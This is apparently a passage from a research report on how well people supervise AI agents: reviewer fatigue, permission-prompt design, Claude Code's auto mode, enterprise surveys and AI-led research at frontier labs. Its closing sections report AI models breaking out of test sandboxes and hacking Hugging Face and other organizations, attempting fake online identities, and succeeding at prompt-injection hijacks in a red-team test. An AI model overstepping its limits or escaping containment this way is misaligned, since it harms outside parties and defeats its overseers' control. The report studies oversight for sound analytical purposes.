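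If that holds for agents, safer models weaken the case for human review more than the earlier formula implies, because people would also catch a smaller share of the remaining harm.

Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of a heart-rhythm disorder in a quarter of cases. That error rate is dangerous for patients, but it suggests that the clinicians did far better than Anthropic's testers. The clinicians had years of training, responsibility for a patient and a single reading to judge.

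Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this research to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who uses an agent has to judge each of its steps while finishing her own task, and the agent produces text faster than she can read it, so she falls back on quick impressions and approving becomes a habit. She also does less of the underlying work, and gradually loses the skill needed to recognise a serious mistake. Mitchell and her co-authors add that training models on users' approvals could make this worse, because the models would learn to produce plans that tired people accept.

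The paper reviews other people's research rather than reporting a new experiment. It has strong evidence from several fields that attention fades, but weaker evidence that supervising agents erodes skill over months or years. The evidence on skill includes personal accounts and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which is weak evidence about whether a programmer can still spot a bad command. Anthropic's experiment can't show skill loss either, because people don't forget how to read a command within one session. The distinction matters for employers because a break can restore attention but not a skill someone has lost or never learned.

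### What makes people catch more

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how much skill matters by having 36 people complete Python tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The defective code still passed the automatic checks, which participants had been warned covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). Beginners fixed about 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

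Using agents a lot didn't seem to teach people to check them. This bears on an objection that Mitchell and colleagues discuss, that people will learn to supervise agents as they learned to judge search results. Feedback may have helped more. Participants saw how their first solutions had turned out before they began the second round of tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of that rise. In ordinary work, people often don't find out what they missed, or find out too late to connect it with a particular approval.

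Participants were also confident when they failed, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden defect. Confidence is no more reliable when an attacker has taken over the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, a study of 303 people by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), only 8.6% noticed that their agent had been turned against them.

Warning people about the risks doesn't obviously help either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The share was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who didn't. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more prompts without close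 review, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

### Replace the approver or redesign the approval

Anthropic's figures, including the 13.6%, are a good argument for replacing human approval with a program that doesn't tire. They also support the view that the usual prompt is a bad way to ask for a person's judgment.

The case for replacement is strongest when the realistic alternative is no check at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Because the reports come only from people who suffered damage, they don't show how common it is. But they suggest that if a company insists on prompts for everything, users may switch the prompts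 off.

The best evidence for redesigning permission prompts comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in an ordinary prompt reveals the problem. The redesigned prompt shows the user's original restriction in quotes, the exact file and recipient, and a notice that the file contains material from the raw rows.

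Eighty volunteers each saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

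Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. With only 20 people per prompt, the last gain, from a full log to a statement of the consequence, could be due to chance. Volunteers also refused more harmless requests as the prompts improved. If an agent made 1,000 harmless requests a day, reviewers who refused 14.2% of them would delay about 142.

Even with the ordinary prompt, volunteers caught harmful actions more than three times as often as the testers in Anthropic's experiment. The two experiments used different commands and different people, and half of the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, so the 75.8% would probably fall in ordinary use.

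One way to keep people alert is to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether they catch them. Mitchell and colleagues include this in a long list of remedies. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that the effect would fade quickly. Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These results rest on very few cases, but if they are roughly right, planted errors would have to be very frequent, and each one would take up working time.

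Better displays can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a new interface for checking an agent's work on the web. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

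Asking less often, and about larger decisions, looks more promising. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each routine request uses up attention that a dangerous one may need later, so sending a reviewer more actions can reduce safety. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a study of 48 people by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, agents took problematic actions less often when oversight was built around a plan, but people's ability to stop such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. Anthropic's usage data fit this pattern, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were presumably unsuitable rather than dangerous, but the rejections at least show that people had read them.

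The two policies can also work together. Hossain and colleagues tested having their monitoring program block actions automatically, with no person involved. In 240 runs in which an attacker tried to misdirect the agent, the number ending in a forbidden action fell from 110 to 13. The number of harmless runs completed fell from 214 to 206, also out of 240. They suggest letting the program decide clear cases and sending people the ones where it lacks evidence. Claude Code already does something similar by returning to manual approval after its program blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Neither team has compared automatic review with people who see a few well-designed requests, when harm is as rare as it is in real work, though that test would best decide between the policies.

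Both policies give up per-action approval for most actions. Mitchell and colleagues, who want people to stay closely involved, recommend that agents act within set limits and that people review related changes in batches. The experiments therefore support passing the first threshold whichever side is right. They give less support for passing the second, where people see mainly finished work. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, who were in roughly that position, accepted 43 of 71 defective programs.

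## Records of use and company surveys

Software keeps a record of how people supervise agents at work, where they decide for themselves whether to approve each command or leave the agent to work unattended. In experiments, volunteers supervise an agent for an hour or two under conditions that researchers have chosen. The most detailed published records come from Anthropic, whose February 2026 study draws on two sources.

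Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code and measure how long the agent works and how often users interrupt it, but nearly all of that work is programming. Anthropic's public API, through which thousands of customers build Claude into their own products, covers a much wider range of work, but Anthropic can't reliably link the separate requests into sessions. It therefore sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API, which are single actions such as running a program or sending an e-mail, and had Claude classify each one from its context.

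### How long agents run and who stops them

A turn in Claude Code begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up study from June, reports that a typical session has about four turns. At that rate, a user would see a turn of 45 minutes or more about once in 250 sessions. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Predictions of when agents will run for days have a weak basis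 in three months of growth followed by a dip.

Experienced users let every action run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with 20% for new users. But they also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent, from approving each step to watching it and stepping in. That is plausible, but most interruptions seem to have had little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also have set harder tasks, which need more guidance. The figures show that these users still steer the agent, but not that they would notice a dangerous mistake, such as deleting the wrong database.

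Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It most often asked the user to choose between approaches (35% of its stops), and in 11% of its stops it asked for approval before acting. An agent that asks at the right moments can make up for a user who isn't watching, but Anthropic doesn't know whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

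### A person involved in 73% of actions

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because its staff checked Claude's classifications and found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement. It might misclassify an agent that moderates a forum, for example, because the agent reads messages from people who have no control over it.

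At least a quarter of the actions therefore ran with nobody visibly involved. Some customers may have reviewed the results later in systems that Anthropic can't see. Involvement is also a much weaker condition than approval, so the 73% doesn't measure the share of actions below the first threshold.

Counting tool calls rather than agents also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps. For example, a programming agent might make 200 tool calls with a person involved, while 20 small office agents make five calls each with nobody involved. A person would then be involved in 200 of the 300 calls, or 67%, although 20 of the 21 agents run alone. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent, so the average is weak evidence of how people supervise agents in other fields, such as finance.

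People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If people supervised mainly according to difficulty, they would be involved more often in the complex tasks. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. This is the cost argument for early autonomy, applied to ordinary use.

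### Do models get less freedom than they can handle?

Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, but the evidence does not fully support this claim. If the claim is right, autonomy could increase quickly without further progress in AI, because users would only have to change their habits or settings.

Anthropic points out that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without the jumps one would expect if new models were the only cause. But better product design or more ambitious tasks could also produce smooth growth, and neither implies that models had unused ability. Data from outside Anthropic look less smooth. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analysed Claude Code use at companies that track their engineering work with Jellyfish's software. The 99.9th percentile there stayed between 70 and 100 minutes with Opus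 4.6, rose above 150 when people first adopted Opus 4.7, and then settled near 90.

Anthropic also has evidence from its own staff, whose success rate with Claude Code on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention can therefore go together with better results. But the models also improved during those months, and staff may have relaxed their supervision as fast as the improvement justified, in which case there would be no overhang.

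The comparison with METR's time horizon is also inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, meaning that it succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a person that long, while the 99.9th percentile of actual turns was about 42 minutes. If Claude works ten times as fast as a person, it would spend 30 minutes on a five-hour task. A 42-minute turn would then be longer than Claude would spend on a task that it fails half the time.

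An agent may spend much of a long turn waiting rather than working. In a small sample of very long runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process, and another that checked something every ten minutes without producing any output. Jellyfish also reports that 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of short ones. But it measures supervision as the share of time the user is active, which would fall as turns got longer even if users behaved the same way. A user who types for one minute and waits one minute is active half the time, but about 1% of the time if the agent runs for 94 minutes.

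The June study gives reason for caution about how much models can handle. Even when users had at least intermediate knowledge of the task, only 28–33% of sessions reached "verified success", which required firm evidence such as passing tests. More than 90% succeeded at least partly, and many successful sessions probably left no firm evidence. Still, only 15% of novices' sessions reached verified success, which suggests that the user's contribution mattered.

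A direct test would give randomly chosen users more freedom and measure both the work finished and the damage done. Anthropic reported in August that customers on its business plans who used automatic review submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. But those customers chose to switch it on, and busy teams may have been more likely to do so. An overhang in routine programming is likely, since so many users loosen their controls and keep them loose, but nobody yet knows how large it is.

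In about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, as classified by a model that read the transcripts. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction, twice as many as when the user kept control of execution. These figures exclude non-interactive runs, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and which probably include the least supervised agents.

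### How automatic review became the default

Claude Code has several permission modes, which Anthropic describes in its documentation:

| Mode | What happens to a proposed action |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user before most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Edits and simple file commands run inside the project folder, and most other actions still need approval |
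| Plan | Claude investigates and proposes a plan, and normally can't edit until the user accepts it |
| Auto | A second model reviews actions that the rules don't already settle, with no routine prompts |
| Don't ask | Read-only and pre-approved actions run, and Claude Code refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything runs immediately without any check |

Manual mode was the default until August 2026, but many people had stopped using it as intended. Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. As of June, 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About 5% had a standing rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive, such as one allowing every Python program.

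Users approved 97% of prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic gave when it first explained how automatic review works. The rise fits the view that approving had become a habit. Standing rules remove mostly routine prompts, so the remaining ones should have been more doubtful and the approval rate should have fallen. Better models or a different mix of users could also explain the rise. The 97% rate alone is weaker evidence that users weren't reading, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user approves 99.9% of them.

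Anthropic released automatic review in stages, first as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), people who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services could turn it on with a special setting starting in early June. *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that a July 10 release widened access on those services.

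On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*. People who had already chosen a different default could keep it. Anthropic left it optional for large organizations on the Enterprise plan, for API customers and on the cloud services, so that administrators could review the change. Anthropic said it planned to change the default there too within about a month. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would get the same default the next week on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and promised to e-mail Enterprise administrators before their default changed.

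By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, on every plan and cloud provider, for anyone with a recent enough version. Organizations set up to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode. Non-interactive runs do too, and because nobody is there to answer a prompt, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the customer has arranged another way to grant it. Administrators can turn off automatic review entirely.

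The new default reduced human supervision for users who had read every prompt, since a program took over their review, but it added a check for users who switched to it after bypassing all checks. The payroll company Gusto adopted automatic review because its engineers were skipping permissions altogether to avoid the prompts, and the program has since blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Supervision at Gusto became tighter, but a count of sessions "without human approval" would show no change.

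In its February study, Anthropic praised Claude's habit of pausing to ask questions as an important kind of oversight and recommended that developers train models to do it. Auto mode works against this recommendation by nudging Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. The program may catch a command that deletes files outside the project, but it won't detect that Claude has spent an hour building the wrong feature.

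Programming had therefore passed the first threshold by the end of 2026, at least in this product. The evidence for the second is weaker. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight, and finished pull requests are ready for people to review in the morning. Garner Health made automatic review the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, and an overnight run is shorter than the days that the second threshold requires.

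### Rival products

OpenAI's programming agent Codex has similar modes, Auto-review and Full Access, though their existence doesn't show how many people use them.

Two products with similar modes can also differ in how safe they are without human supervision. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and files could hijack the agents. The firm tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded in Auto-review mode and 19.03% succeeded in Full Access mode.

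Anthropic paid for the comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared. Ten attempts at the same scenario are likely to end the same way, so a score of zero is less reassuring than it looks. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, about 4% of similar scenarios could still succeed.

Products differ more outside programming, as the earlier comparison of ChatGPT Agent and Comet showed. An inventory such as the AI Agent Index shows which controls exist, but not which settings customers choose. Claude Code's history suggests that a large share of customers will choose settings other than those the developer intended.

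### Agents that stay on and agents that spend money

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, where it can keep running between instructions. Such agents are hard to count because no single company sees all their activity. Jellyfish Research plans to study OpenClaw and similar tools such as Hermes and NemoClaw, but its existing figures cover only Claude Code.

Some activity of this kind appears in Anthropic's API sample, though the company can see little of the software that produced it. Claude rated groups of similar actions for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10. The most autonomous groups included "heartbeat" checks, in which an agent regularly looks at whether a system is working (8.0 for autonomy, 1.1 for risk), and mailbox monitoring to alert people to urgent messages (7.5 and 1.7).

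An agent that watches a mailbox for a month arguably meets the second threshold already, because it has an assigned goal, works for longer than a few days, and contacts people only when something unusual happens. But ordinary e-mail filters have done much the same for decades. Forecasters who expect agents to work alone for days have harder work in mind, such as building a product or running a research project, where early decisions affect everything that follows. An always-on agent can run for months without ever doing more than two minutes of connected work, so showing that an agent had completed such a project would require linking its actions over several days, which Anthropic can't do for API customers.

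The third threshold includes control over money. The most relevant activity in Anthropic's sample is the cryptocurrency trading mentioned earlier, which scored 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk. The low risk score is consistent with simulated trades or small sums. Nothing in the sample shows that any agent holds funds its owner couldn't take back.

In a VentureBeat survey, 21% of companies couldn't stop an AI agent's runaway spending in real time (Plumb, 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*). Agents can run up large computing bills because every step costs money. This is a serious gap in supervision, but it doesn't reach the third threshold. The agent has no lasting authority over the budget, because the company can cancel its access within hours of discovering the bill.

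### What companies say they allow

Surveys cover many more fields than Claude Code's records do, but the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services asked 603 business and technology leaders about agents, in research sponsored by Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software. According to Fortune (2025), only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes autonomously, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. Pogorelec (November 2026) reported in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own.

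The results of 6% and, 16 months later, over 50% could both have been true on the same day, so they do not show that autonomy rose by that much. For the 6% result, "fully trust", "core" and "autonomously" each rule out many companies, whereas a company with a single agent that files invoices unaided can say that its AI can act on its own.

*Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 programmers and technology workers in 177 countries by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Use of agents at work had risen sharply in a year, but most organizations still limited their autonomy, and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) also surveyed practitioners and, according to Anthropic's summary, found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised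 by people.

Business leaders expect this to change. Deloitte, which sells advice on adopting AI, reported in *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) that 61% of the leaders it surveyed expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people providing oversight. That fits the first threshold better than the third. In the same survey, 75% of leaders agreed that people working with agents create more value than automation by agents alone.

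### Did companies become more cautious in August 2026?

The news outlet VentureBeat surveys companies that use AI, and one of its questions comes unusually close to measuring what agents are permitted to do. It asks whether a company lets agents put certain changes into production (the live systems that customers use) based on automated tests alone, without human review. Plumb (2026) reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the share of companies that allow this, or are building toward it within the next year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

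Two earlier reports, *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* and a summary by Renascence, give figures for June and July:

| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies or respondents surveyed | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow unreviewed production changes or are preparing to | 66% | 75% | 56% |
| Had an agent or AI feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers | 50% | 49% | 61% |

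These percentages cover different groups. The July and August figures of 75% and 56% cover only companies that deploy autonomous agents, and the 61% covers only those that test before release. Including the other companies surveyed in August lowers the share that allow or are preparing for unreviewed changes from 56% to 47%. June's 66% may also include companies that don't deploy autonomous agents, so the table doesn't reliably show a rise followed by a fall.

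Random variation alone is unlikely to explain the drop of 19 percentage points from July to August. With samples of this size, two surveys of the same population would usually differ by less than about 12 points. Plumb argues that the drop is real because it also appeared among people with the final say over AI purchases, among whom the share fell from 88% to 61%.

But the respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and different people answered each month. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Large companies rarely adopt software that fast, so the August respondents probably worked at rather different companies from the July ones. The survey is therefore weak evidence that companies in general became more cautious.

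The 56% figure also overstates what companies were doing in August, because it includes plans. Among companies with autonomous agents, 32% already allowed unreviewed production changes for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were building toward it. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from only 20% in July. The 32% is the figure to track over time because it measures current practice, and companies can abandon their plans.

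The gap between companies' stated trust and their behavior is clearest in the June survey. Two-thirds of respondents allowed or were preparing for unreviewed changes, but only 5% fully trusted the automated tests that would replace the reviewer. In VentureBeat's own account, carried by Machine Learning Times, the most common complaint was that test results didn't match what happened in real use. These companies may still be acting reasonably. If an agent can only change the wording of a help page, a mistake does little harm, and by the earlier formula a review may cost more than it saves even when the tests are poor.

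Claude Code's records show that many users skip approval prompts, while many companies say in surveys that they insist on human review. These findings seem to conflict partly because managers answer the surveys and programmers choose their own settings. They also cover different stages of the work. A programmer can let an agent edit and test code all afternoon without approval, and her company can still require someone to read the result before customers get it. Adobe's merchandising team works this way, running its agents in auto mode and sending engineers finished pull requests to review.

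Anthropic's auto mode makes the same division. By default, it blocks Claude from releasing changes to production, approving its own pull requests or merging a pull request that no person has approved. At most companies in these surveys, the remaining check comes at release. In August, 27% of all respondents also let low-risk agents release changes without that check. Later failures and reversals at these companies would be the best evidence of how far autonomy can spread.

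## Inside the AI companies: research agents, a breach and a pause

An AI company's staff are usually the first to use its new models, as happened with Mythos Preview. The company may earn more from an agent that helps build its next model than from one it sells.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety group Apollo Research, predicted that AI companies would first use their most advanced systems internally. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers these companies have, so a company that automates their work can extend its lead and use that lead to automate more. Stix and colleagues thought companies might then release less and keep some systems internal permanently. They also thought the companies might run internal systems with weaker safeguards, though they had no public evidence either way.

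Outsiders can't test models they don't have access to, so they depend largely on what the companies publish. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much of their research was being done by AI.

### OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and the count includes agents started by other agents. Before June, the organization's agents had run for fewer total hours than its people worked.

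eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human workday. A researcher could reach that with three agents running beside her during office hours, or with one agent that she never switches off. The second arrangement would be much closer to the second threshold, but the average doesn't distinguish them. OpenAI does report that a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once, so at least part of the total comes from agents working in parallel.

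Running time is also not the same as output, since an agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless described the figure as more than three days of research output for each human day. Use varies widely among researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

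OpenAI said it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September, a step toward the automated researcher it wants by March 2028. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher days. OpenAI also did the measuring itself. Even if outsiders confirmed the result, it would not show that the second threshold had been passed, because the definition allows a person to direct the agent throughout.

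OpenAI's data on how often people intervened are more informative. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the rest, an agent did at least half a day's human work without help. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The omitted tasks probably include much of the open-ended research that agents do worst, so agents may need more help than the data suggest.

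OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Code dominated in January, and by August the agents were spending much more of their output on troubleshooting technical problems and monitoring experiments. One team had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems. High-level planning was still a very small share of output, which fits OpenAI's statement that people set research priorities, choose which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

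However, OpenAI measured that share in tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces, and plans are short. If an agent wrote a one-page plan and then 200 pages of code, about 0.5% of its output would count as planning, even if the plan determined all the code. By contrast, agents account for about 76% of all hours worked, at 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. Neither figure measures how many decisions people have handed over.

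### Anthropic's estimates and METR's review

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September, proposes that companies track how much research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) put "leads" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The word could mislead, because people still supervised the work.

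This estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be poor judges of who led a project. The rise may also look more sudden than it was. If Claude did 45% of the work on many projects in February and 55% in August, a rule that credited the larger contributor would count all of those projects as led by Claude in August and none in February.

According to an October securities filing reported by Infobae, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Such shares depend on what the company counts. In news reports on Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, the share was 80% in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and over 90% in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

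Code output can rise 45-fold without research becoming 45 times as fast, and Kwa, a researcher at METR, has analyzed how the two can differ. If engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and each piece of code still needed as much of that other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. Since output rose far more than that, much of the new code must need less human thought, and it may also be worth less. The Next Web reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as the cost argument for early autonomy would predict.

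Choosing what to do next is closer to the core of research than writing code. The Next Web describes an internal experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is fast improvement, but a long project contains many such choices, and a few bad ones can waste weeks.

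The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its earlier rate. Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, though the companies give it access to models.

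| Finding | Who produced it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (mid-August) | OpenAI | Running time |
| Help needed in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | OpenAI, with an AI classifier | Interventions, where the outcome was clear |
| Claude led 26% of research and development (August) | Anthropic, with ratings from its own models | Who led the work, under human supervision |
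| Claude wrote over 90% of code (September) | Anthropic, in a securities filing | Code contributions |
| Progress about twice as fast as before | METR, with Anthropic's data | Improvement on well-specified tasks |

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analyzed the tests. Lorica adds that the estimate drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Readers can't resolve this uncertainty themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

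Redaction can protect trade secrets, but it can also make the public version of a document sound more certain than the private one. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The two versions are consistent, but only people with access to the private one knew how close the estimate was to two.

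In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher in May about Anthropic's February report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that a staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the level of risk. Outside reviewers can therefore correct a company's account if the company gives them access.

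These figures suggest that AI companies have passed the first threshold in much of their research, and that assignments are getting longer. None of them shows how many agents worked for days without a person checking on them, so it is unclear whether the companies have passed the second threshold.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The agent had taken many thousands of actions, and Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. On July 21, OpenAI said that the agent was its own. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released.

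OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get information that would help them complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

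OpenAI had permitted attacks inside the test, but the models went beyond that permission, so the breach was not a case of a company granting an agent more autonomy. For supervision, this is more worrying than a model misusing freedom its owner chose to give it, because a company can't control an agent's reach by setting rules if the agent can break out of the environment where they apply.

Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests earlier in the year. Nobody had detected the break-ins at the time, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs. If each incident took up one run, a random check of 5,000 runs would have had about a 90% chance of missing all three. Companies that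 only spot-check their agents can therefore miss serious events for months.

The UK AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) attributes two of the actions to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to Mythos 5.

Some experts were less alarmed. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) quotes the view that people had built the test environments badly and could have prevented the incidents. The models were also pursuing their assigned tasks, with safeguards deliberately relaxed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that stories of dangerous models help OpenAI raise money because investors conclude that the models are powerful.

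These points make it less likely that the models had a hidden aim. They are less reassuring about supervision, because the plan included relaxed safeguards but not an escape. A company also gains little from admitting that it failed to contain its product. Kahn reports that OpenAI did not disclose another incident, in which a different group of its agents took over a page on a German wiki. Incident-reporting laws may improve disclosure, but only of incidents that companies notice.

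### What OpenAI paused

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while other research continued. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. This stage of training does much to turn a text predictor into a capable agent.

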